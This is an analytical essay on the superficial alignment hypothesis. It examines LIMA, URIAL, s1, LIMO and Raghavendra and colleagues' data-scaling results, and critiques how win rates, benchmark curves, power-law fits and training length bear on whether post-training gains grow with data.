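# The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis and Whether Post-Training Gains Scale with Data

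## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the case for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In May 2023, researchers at Meta AI and several universities proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in the first and largest stage, and later training mainly settles the form of its answers. If that is right, a developer needs only a small, carefully chosen set of examples to turn a strong model into an assistant. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx disputed the hypothesis in 2024, arguing that benchmark scores keep rising as the number of examples grows.

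### From base model to assistant

In pre-training, the developer uses a vast body of text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but makes a poor assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes how a base model, when asked a question, may repeat it, make up further questions, add loosely related background, or answer incoherently and unhelpfully.

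Post-training covers all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce the responses that a good assistant would give to a set of prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grades come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. For math problems, a program can check the final answer instead. In this debate, "alignment" means the post-training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. AI safety researchers use the word more broadly, for the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

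Much of the dispute is about how to measure the result. A win rate is how often a judge, human or model, prefers one model's response to another's. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right. The two measures can diverge. A judge may reward a polite tone or clear layout and overlook an error, and Lin and colleagues warn that win rates tend to favour longer responses. Tone does not affect a benchmark score, but a correct answer can still be marked wrong if the grading program does not recognise its format.

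### The hypothesis and the LIMA experiment

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the hypothesis as the claim that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it answers people. Pre-training text includes quarrels, recipes, exam papers and encyclopaedia entries, and a base model can write in the style of any of them. On this view, alignment narrows that range to one subdistribution, the style of a helpful assistant.

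Zhou and colleagues draw a corollary from this. If alignment is largely about style, one could "sufficiently tune" a base model with "a rather small set of examples". The corollary is the easiest part to test, but it is vague because they never say how good a model must be for its tuning to count as sufficient. Later researchers tried to fix this with a formal restatement.

To test the idea, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens. They used no reinforcement learning. Four hundred examples came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The team wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and uniform responses, so they took only top Stack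 Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They named the model LIMA, for "less is more for alignment".

For the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of rival models, and either chose the better response or judged neither better. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, then the state of the art, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The team also rated 50 LIMA responses individually, and judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent.

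LIMA also beat Alpaca 65B, which is perhaps the more telling result. Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca 65B themselves by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, so the two models differ only in their fine-tuning. But the Alpaca examples came from an automatic process that favoured quantity over quality, so the comparison does not show whether LIMA won because 1,000 examples are enough or because 52,000 mediocre ones do harm.

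To separate these explanations, the team ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They used a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. With 2,000 training examples in each case, filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by half a point, and the varied questions of Stack Exchange beat the uniform "how to" questions of wikiHow. The grade stayed flat when the team increased the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold.

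This flat line is the paper's best evidence that the quantity of data matters little, but that evidence is narrower than it seems. All the data came from one source, and the grading scale favours presentation. Its top grade calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and a 6 differs from a 5 mainly in being well organised. A model could have become better at algebra as its training set grew and still produced much the same line.

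LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogues, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In another trial, six examples with elaborate formatting were enough for the model to write a structured marketing plan, though none of the six was a marketing plan. The team concluded that the model could already hold a conversation and needed only a little training to bring out that ability. This seems more plausible than 30 dialogues teaching it to understand conversation from nothing, although ten conversations are too few to establish the exact percentages.

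### The objection that LIMA measured only preferences

Within the year, a forum post titled *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* criticized the paper for relying on human preferences. Its author found no benchmark results, either on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on whether the model's code ran. The author argued that users care whether an assistant is right, and that asking people which of two responses they prefer is a poor proxy for correctness.

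The post also criticized the headline figures for counting ties as successes. To remove the ties, its author assumed that a judge's preference for LIMA follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the judge names a winner only when the preference exceeds a threshold ε in either direction. Suppose LIMA wins in a fraction *a* of cases and loses in a fraction *b*. Then (μ − ε)/σ = Φ⁻¹(*a*) and (μ + ε)/σ = Φ⁻¹(1 − *b*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the two is μ/σ, and Φ(μ/σ) is the share of cases in which the judge prefers LIMA, however slightly. Against GPT-4, with *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.57, this share is 29%.

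| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

There was also a complaint about safety. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but Zhou and colleagues chose most of the test prompts themselves and did not report how the rival models did on the same 30.

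LIMA's defenders can answer much of this criticism. One commenter under the post thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, since test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly made. The commenter also pointed out that GPT-4 was the strongest model available at the time, which made it a very hard comparison. Losing to GPT-4 also does not count against the hypothesis that nearly everything comes from pre-training, because GPT-4 and LLaMA were pre-trained differently.

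Another commenter observed that MMLU tests capability, which alignment training was unlikely to improve, and the post's author agreed that it is no test of alignment. This defends LIMA but also exposes a gap in its evidence. Under the hypothesis, alignment adds almost no capability, so LLaMA 65B should score about the same on a capability benchmark after 1,000 examples as after 52,000, provided that it answers in a readable form both times. Zhou and colleagues had both models and could have checked this. Their preference data are fair evidence that a small dataset can produce a pleasing assistant, but they leave the half of the hypothesis about knowledge and capabilities largely untested.

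### What changes between a base model and its aligned version

Lin and colleagues tested that half more directly. They gave 1,000 prompts to an aligned model and recorded its responses. For each token in a response, they gave the corresponding base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had produced. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "Thank", and the openings of refusals and safety warnings. For words that carried the substance of an answer, such as the name of a dog breed in reply to a question about dogs, the base model mostly ranked the same token first. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, and the differences shrank as a response went on.

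This evidence is striking, but the method has one weakness. The base model always continues from the aligned model's text, so the experiment shows only that its predictions agree with the aligned model's when the preceding words are already right. In a response of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about sixteen positions, and a wrong token at one of them can spoil the rest of the response, especially in a calculation.

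In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues dropped the borrowed words and instead put a fixed prompt, URIAL, before every question to an untouched base model. The prompt contains general instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of a polished assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. With the prompt, the base model Mistral-7b averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its maker's own fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for a version trained with both SFT and RLHF. The weaker Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33 with the prompt, below the tuned version's 4.47. So a prompt can replace post-training when the base model is good enough, at least on this kind of grading. The exceptions were mathematics and coding, where the open models did poorly with or without the prompt, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge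 that such tasks may still require tuning.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether aligned models give any information that one cannot get from a base model. They found that an aligned model tends to combine in one long response the information that a base model would spread over several. When given sample exchanges and rough hints about the content, base models produced responses as similar to those of aligned models as the aligned models' responses were to one another. Lake and colleagues take this as further support for the hypothesis. However, the hints supply part of what the response should contain, so the result shows that the base model can produce such a response, but not that it would choose that content unaided. Similarity to an aligned model's response also doesn't guarantee that either response is correct.

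### From style to mathematical reasoning

Few people would dispute the hypothesis if it applied only to tone and layout. In early 2025, two teams extended it to competition mathematics and reported the kind of benchmark scores that LIMA lacked. Both used AIME 2024, which consists of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so tone and layout don't affect the score.

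In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 hard questions, each paired with a reasoning trace (a long written-out train of thought) from a Google model. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the team also kept the model from stopping early by suppressing the end of its reasoning and appending the word "Wait". A revised model, s1.1, was trained on the same questions with traces from DeepSeek's r1, a stronger reasoning model. It scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 without being kept from stopping early, and 94.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

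More data of the same kind hardly helped. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions gave 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the 1,000 selected from it. The difference is one problem, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. A random thousand from the pool reached only 36.7%, so the choice of examples mattered a lot. Perhaps the most suggestive detail is that only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set were correct. Wrong solutions seem a poor way to teach mathematics, but they could still get a model to write out long, self-checking arguments using mathematics it had already learned. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the ability to reason was present from pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates it", and they liken this to LIMA's hypothesis.

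In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about reasoning. They hypothesize that where pre-training has supplied the relevant knowledge, a few well-made demonstrations can elicit sophisticated reasoning, meaning that they make the model reliably show an ability it already had. Starting from the same Qwen model and using 800 examples, they reached 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH500. (The first version of the paper used 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME; the research group's project page, GAIR's *LIMO* (2025), now lists the 800-example set as the current one.) Across a wider set of benchmarks, their model averaged 78.1%. The same starting model averaged 49.9% with no extra training, 58.3% after training on a public dataset of 114,000 examples, and 32.3% after training on another of 100,000.

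The result depends heavily on the starting model. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the same 800 examples, it scored 9.2% on AIME. Within the newer family, scores ranged from 2.5% for a model with 3 billion weights to 68.3% for one with 72 billion. We would expect this if the hypothesis is true, since demonstrations could then only draw out abilities the model already has.

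Neither team started from a base model, since Alibaba had already post-trained the versions labelled "Instruct" and "Chat". The few hundred new examples therefore came on top of an unknown amount of earlier fine-tuning, and some of the gap between the old Qwen and the new may come from post-training as well. The hypothesis also depends on what counts as "format", which in LIMA meant the manner of a helpful reply. If pages of trial, checking and correction count too, the hypothesis could explain almost any improvement from a small dataset, and it becomes difficult to say what would refute it.

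The gains continued past 800 examples. Ye and colleagues ranked their pool of 2,125 questions by the quality of the solutions and trained on the best 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000. Most of the AIME gain came from the first 400, which raised the score from 16.5% to 57.5%. Training on 2,000 raised it further to 69.6%, even though each larger set added lower-quality solutions. MATH500 was already near its ceiling with 400 examples, and its score rose only from 94.8% to 95.8% with 2,000.

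## The case that gains grow with data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested whether more fine-tuning data makes a model better at tasks with right and wrong answers, which Zhou and colleagues had not checked. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data, giving it a commercial interest in the answer. But the base models and main datasets are public, so other teams can repeat the experiments.

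### Three claims

Raghavendra and colleagues divide the hypothesis into three claims. The knowledge claim is that a model learns all its knowledge in pre-training. The style claim is that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities. The saturation claim is that a few examples can "saturate" a model's performance on a task, so further examples would add nothing.

The knowledge and saturation claims are both stronger than what Zhou and colleagues wrote. They said that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" during pretraining. Without the "almost", a single fact learned in fine-tuning would refute the claim. They also said that a small set of examples could "sufficiently tune" a model. A model may be good enough for its users even if more data would still improve it, so a rising benchmark curve would refute the saturation claim but not the original one. However,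 researchers can test the stronger wording with a benchmark curve, which is hardly possible with the vaguer original.

### Benchmark scores and the number of examples

The team fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one task at a time. They avoided the "Instruct" versions because the developers had probably already trained those on similar tasks. For each task, they trained separate copies of a model on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as the dataset's size allowed, and they also tested the base model without fine-tuning. Every run lasted three epochs (passes through the dataset), so a larger dataset also meant longer training.

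For mathematics they used a version of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in which each solution splits the problem into smaller questions, answers them in turn, and gives the final answer after a fixed marker. For multihop questions, which require chaining two facts, they adapted the SubQA dataset. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model must first recall that this was Shirley Temple, and then that Temple was Chief of Protocol. They tested coding with HumanEval+ and instruction following with IFEval. All tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples.

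Raghavendra and colleagues report that scores on all these tasks follow a power law, P = a·D^(1/b), where P is the score in percent, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The score for a single example is a, and a larger b means a slower rise. For Llama-3-8B on math, a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. With 100 examples, the formula gives 19.47 × 100^(1/7.66), or about 35.5%. With 1,000 it gives 48.0%, and with the full 7,500 it gives 62.4%. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35.

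The same calculation for the other tasks shows how much the slope varies. The values come from the fitted curves for Llama-3-8B, and the last column uses the whole training set.

| Task (training set) | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K, 7,500) | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Multihop questions (SubQA, 2,700) | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Coding (StarCoder Self-Align, 10,000) | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% |
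| Instruction following (Conifer, 5,000) | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| Instruction following (Dolly, 15,000) | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% |

The math results are a serious problem for the saturation claim. The score rises by 14 points after the first thousand examples, and even 62% is well short of what the model can reach. Meta reports 79.6% on GSM8K for its own post-trained version of Llama-3-8B, although its test prompt included eight worked examples and its post-training used over 10 million human-annotated examples. The coding results are weaker evidence, since a hundredfold increase in data raises the score by only seven points.

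GSM8K questions may have leaked into the pre-training data, so the team also tested the math models on GSM1k, a privately held set of similar problems, and saw a similar trend.

The fits also partly support LIMA. The curves for different models do not cross, so the better base model stays ahead at every dataset size. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the curve for Llama-3-70B gives 69% on math with 1,000 examples, more than the 8B model reaches with all 7,500. Raghavendra and colleagues take this as a sign of how much pre-training matters. Data quality also matters. Conifer contains prompts with many explicit constraints, much like those in IFEval, while Dolly's prompts are plainer. The two curves start from almost the same value of a, but at 5,000 examples they give about 64% for Conifer and 46% for Dolly.

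A power law of this kind also means that each additional example helps less than the one before. In a later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra wrote that a small amount of SFT gives a model the style of multistep reasoning, and that more is useful but expensive for the marginal gain. This falls well short of rejecting LIMA outright. A developer who only needs an adequate model might reasonably stop at 1,000 examples.

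### When the judge prefers the wrong answers

LIMA's main evidence was win rates, and Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether more accurate models win more often. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from the task itself. They scored both on the benchmark and had GPT-4o compare their responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

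| | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multihop questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On math, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong about six times in seven. Perhaps the LIMA model's full, chatty explanations looked more helpful than the other model's terse chain of questions and sums. Human judges might not have done much better. Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, close to the workers' 82% agreement with each other, although their prompts were more general. On the multihop questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model. The experiment shows that win rates can be badly misleading, but not that they usually are.

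It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself. Both models had 1,000 examples, so the comparison varies the kind of data and leaves the amount fixed. A defender of LIMA could even welcome the 46.5%, since it took only a small dataset to get there. Some of the 32-point gap may also be a matter of format. The LIMA examples do not teach the marker that comes before a GSM8K answer, and an automatic grader that relied on it would miss some correct answers. (The multihop accuracy of 36% is also well above the 28% on the fitted curve, but that test has only 100 questions.)

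### What kind of mistakes remain

If extra examples taught only format, they should eliminate only format errors. To check this, the team collected wrong responses from Llama-3 models at four levels of training: none, 100 examples, 1,000 examples, and the whole dataset. GPT-4o labelled each response for format and reasoning errors, and for calculation errors in math. A response could have more than one kind of error.

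Format errors mostly disappeared by 100 examples, but reasoning errors and total mistakes kept falling as the dataset grew. This is the most persuasive part of the error analysis because once nearly every response has the required format, learning that format can't explain further gains in accuracy.

Raghavendra and colleagues also make a much weaker statistical argument. They use r², which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line and equals 1 for a perfect fit. For Llama-3-8B, the r² between reasoning errors and total mistakes was 0.98 on math and 0.99 on multihop questions. For format errors it was lower, at 0.93 and 0.83. They conclude that the gains come from better reasoning.

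But there are only four levels of training, and almost any two quantities that both fall over four levels will have a high r². With so few points, the difference between 0.98 and 0.93 means very little. The comparison is also circular, because the reasoning errors are part of the total. If nine in ten wrong answers contained a reasoning error at every level of training, the r² would be exactly 1, whatever had caused the number of wrong answers to fall.

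The label "reasoning" is also broad. In the multihop test, GPT-4o marked a reasoning error whenever an intermediate step was wrong, so a model that named the wrong actress would get that label even if its logic was sound and it had only misremembered a fact. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for another ambiguity when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". If a model is only learning to apply reasoning it already has, the style claim is still too narrow, but the gains need not be new capabilities.

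### Teaching a model the news

To test the knowledge claim, the team built Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff Meta gives for Llama-3-8B's pre-training data. Each event has a direct question and a multihop question, which combines the new fact with one that the model probably knows from pre-training. For example, one direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multihop version asks who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

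The team compared the base model with a copy post-trained on multihop questions that contained no information from after the cutoff. This taught the model to write down the relevant event before reasoning through the steps. They introduced the news either by fine-tuning each model on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response, or by putting the relevant event in the prompt without changing the weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

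| | Direct: base | Direct: post-trained | Multihop: base | Multihop: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new facts | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the facts | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| With the fact in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that post-training for reasoning makes a model better at learning new knowledge and at using it. There is good evidence that it makes the model better at using knowledge. When the fact was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to store it, the post-trained model answered 71% of the multihop questions and the base model answered 34%. Generic tuning accounts for part of this difference, since a base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples reached 48% with the fact in the prompt.

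The evidence that the post-trained model stores facts better is weak. It scores higher than the base model after fine-tuning on the facts, but it also scored higher before. Fine-tuning raised the base model's score by 57 points on direct questions and 25 on multihop ones, and the post-trained model's by 49 and 28. Because the post-trained model had less room to improve, a fairer measure is the share of initially missed questions that each model later got right. The post-trained model has a modest lead on this measure, with 72% against 62% on direct questions and 38% against 28% on multihop ones, but with 100 questions of each type, this could easily be chance. The direct scores are also a poor test of learning, because the models trained on those questions.

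The multihop scores are therefore the better evidence against the knowledge claim. Neither model had trained on those questions, and both improved by 25 points or more once the facts were in their weights. The strict claim that all knowledge comes from pre-training is false. Zhou and colleagues' weaker "almost entirely" still holds, because a hundred news items are a tiny amount of data compared with the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.

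In the first row of the table, the model's score on direct questions rose from 8 to 32, even though post-training could not have taught it any of the news. This may be partly because the base model is bad at answering questions in general. Even with the event in the prompt, it got only 49% of the direct questions right, and GPT-4o graded the responses under instructions to reject any that gave related information without answering the question.

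Another possibility is that writing down the event first helps the model recall it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) found that current models answer more factual questions correctly when they reason first, even if the question has only one step. When the researchers supplied the related facts from the reasoning along with the question, the model kept most of the benefit with its reasoning switched off. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95–98% of the facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia, but cannot recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning first. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that training can improve this kind of recall. All three studies used newer models than Llama-3-8B, so they make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

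Stated cutoffs are unreliable, so a model may be able to recall facts that were supposed to be too recent to be in its weights. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of anything after its cutoff but gave information about a later meeting when the prompt included a hint. The paper warns that the real cutoff may be a few months after the stated one. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, found that the knowledge of many models declines in stages instead of ending on one date. They also point out that a model can guess some answers about events it has never seen. The Spotify question is a good example, because Miley Cyrus released "Flowers" in January 2023 and it was a huge hit by March.

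The 24 extra points are a gain in access, whatever the mix of causes, and LIMA's defenders would call this elicitation. The same gain probably explains much of the post-trained model's lead in the second row.

### The cost of new facts

Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge. In May 2024, four months before Raghavendra and colleagues published, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that a model learns unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts it already knows. As the model learned the unfamiliar facts, its tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, rose linearly. Stopping training early limited the damage. Gekhman and colleagues took these results as support for the view that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pre-training and learn to use it more efficiently in fine-tuning.

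Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same problem in Facts100. Because their models wrote down the event before answering, GPT-4o could check whether the details were correct. Base models often hallucinated details even after fine-tuning on the facts. Post-training for reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Putting the event in the prompt worked better than storing it in the weights.

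Later work suggests that this damage can be avoided. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy did not drop this way when they trained the model only on known facts. When they penalized the model for drifting from the output of an earlier copy of itself, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

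In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues updated only the model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The model learned to answer in the required format but picked up only 1% of the new facts, so learning a format and learning facts are partly separate processes, much as LIMA supposed. In a further experiment, new facts about invented but realistic names made the model forget some of what it already knew, while up to a million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. This suggests that the forgetting came from interference between similar items, not from a lack of capacity.

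A model may still be unable to reason with a fact it has stored. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models answered up to 80% of questions that resembled their training data, but scored 0% on a test of advanced reasoning about the new information. They also recalled nothing about new entities with uncommon names. The post-trained model's 55% on the multihop questions in Facts100 is high by comparison. A likely reason is that the news in Facts100 is about people and places that a model already knows well from pre-training, so fine-tuning has much less to add.

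## Do the gains follow a power law, and does more data cause them?

The rising curves do not answer either question. A score can keep rising without following a power law. It can also rise with dataset size for a reason other than the added data, such as the longer training that usually comes with more examples.

### What the exponent measures

If the score P follows P = a·D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples, then ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/b), however many there were to start with. The table gives this factor for the smaller models, calculated from the constants that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted.

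| | Math | Multihop questions | Coding | Instructions (Conifer) | Instructions (Dolly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.17 |

These factors are ratios, so a model that starts with a lower score has a larger factor for the same gain in points. On coding, Llama-2-7B has a factor of 1.38 and Llama-3-8B has a factor of 1.10, but both models' fitted scores rise by about seven points between 100 and 10,000 examples. Llama-2-7B goes from 7.5% to 14.4%, and Llama-3-8B goes from 33.0% to 40.2%.

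Every b in Raghavendra and colleagues' power laws is above 1, so each new example adds less than the one before, even for the largest models. This contradicts their statement that the curves of larger models bend upwards, with "an increasing rate of improvements" as the data grows. Any power law bends upwards on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which may explain the statement. Larger models do tend to gain more points. On math, going from 100 examples to 7,500 adds about 32 points for Llama-3-70B and 28 for Llama-3-8B. But each tenfold increase in data multiplies the larger model's score by less, 1.29 against 1.37. With the Conifer data, the larger model has the higher factor, 1.21 against 1.19.

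### Whether the curve is a power law

A power law has no upper limit, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For Llama-3-70B on math, a = 32.07 and b = 9.07, so the formula reaches 100% at (100/32.07)^9.07, or about 30,000 examples, only four times the size of the GSM8K training set. The true curve must therefore flatten faster than the formula somewhere beyond the measured range, and for this model not far beyond it. The formula also gives a score of zero with no examples, so it can't describe a base model that gets some questions right.

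Raghavendra and colleagues compare their result to the scaling laws of pre-training. Those laws mostly describe loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and has no ceiling of this kind. They also cite research showing that performance on specific tasks is much harder to predict than loss.

Even within the measured range, there is little evidence for a power law over other curves. Given the dataset sizes used, each math curve has at most five data points and each multihop curve at most four, while the formula has two constants to fit. The team reports no comparison with another formula. An obvious alternative is a logarithmic curve, on which each tenfold increase in data adds a fixed amount to the score instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor.

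For Llama-3-8B on math, a logarithmic curve that matches the fitted power law at 100 and 7,500 examples stays within two points of it between those sizes. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of nearly three points. On the 100-question multihop test, the margin is about nine points. The two formulas differ clearly only on much larger datasets. At 75,000 examples, the power law gives 84% and the logarithmic curve gives 77%.

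The constants are also unstable. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted Llama-3-8B twice, once to compare model families and once to compare model sizes. The two values of b were 7.66 and 7.28 on math, 7.77 and 6.91 on multihop questions, and 11.90 and 13.52 with the Conifer data. The second set of fits may use fewer points, because the team ran fewer experiments with the 70B models to save money. Both fits give nearly the same math score within the measured range, but the exponent is not a reliable way to predict the effect of a much larger dataset.

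### More examples also meant more training

Each gradient update adjusts a model's weights after one batch of examples. For models of up to 13 billion weights, Raghavendra and colleagues used batches of 2 examples for the smallest datasets, 8 for those of up to 1,000 examples, and 16 for larger ones. Every run lasted three epochs, so the number of updates is three times the number of examples divided by the batch size, or 150 updates for 100 examples, 375 for 1,000, and about 1,406 for 7,500.

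The largest math run therefore had 75 times as much data as the smallest and more than nine times as many updates, and its higher score could come from either. To separate the two effects, one could train on 1,000 examples for about eleven epochs, which also takes about 1,406 updates. If the score stayed near 48%, the rise to 62% would be due to the additional examples, whereas a score close to 62% would mean that longer training explained most of the gain. The team reports no such run, but they found that batch size had a big effect on results with the smaller datasets, so the low end of their curves depends partly on training settings.

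Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, made this kind of comparison for long reasoning traces. They fine-tuned three base models on nested samples from a public dataset covering math, code, instructions and conversation. They used a batch size of one, so the number of updates equals the number of examples times the number of epochs. They held this product at 51,200 while using fewer examples and more epochs. The table gives the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

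| Examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 25,600 | 2 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 800 | 64 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

All three models did worst with the most data. Olmo3-7B scored 39% after seeing 1,600 examples 32 times and 17% after seeing 51,200 examples once. The comparison even favoured the large dataset slightly, because the team used the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) that worked best for each model in one pass over all 51,200 examples.

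Repeating examples also helps only up to a point. Qwen3-4B scored highest with 6,400 examples, and its score fell by more than half when the team used only 400 and repeated them more often. Gains generally stopped once a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, and the smallest model reached that point soonest. The models' loss on held-out examples kept rising while their benchmark scores improved, so by the usual test they were overfitting well before the gains stopped.

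### Unfinished answers

Much of the difference came from unfinished answers. Kopiczko and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 tokens per answer and gave no credit if the model was still reasoning at that point. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32.

On GPQA, Olmo3-7B answered 13% of all questions correctly after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 40% after 16 epochs on 3,200. Counting only the answers it finished, the scores were 43% and 41%. Most of the gap on GPQA therefore seems to come from learning to end an answer. The two versions may still differ in how well they reason, because the single-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions. The result may also be different on AIME, where a model can't guess from four options.

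Stopping at the right point is arguably part of an answer's format, so this result partly fits the view of LIMA's defenders. But it also shows that a format can be hard to learn. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, format errors mostly disappeared within 100 short examples, whereas here 51,200 long examples, each seen once, were not enough to teach the model when to stop.

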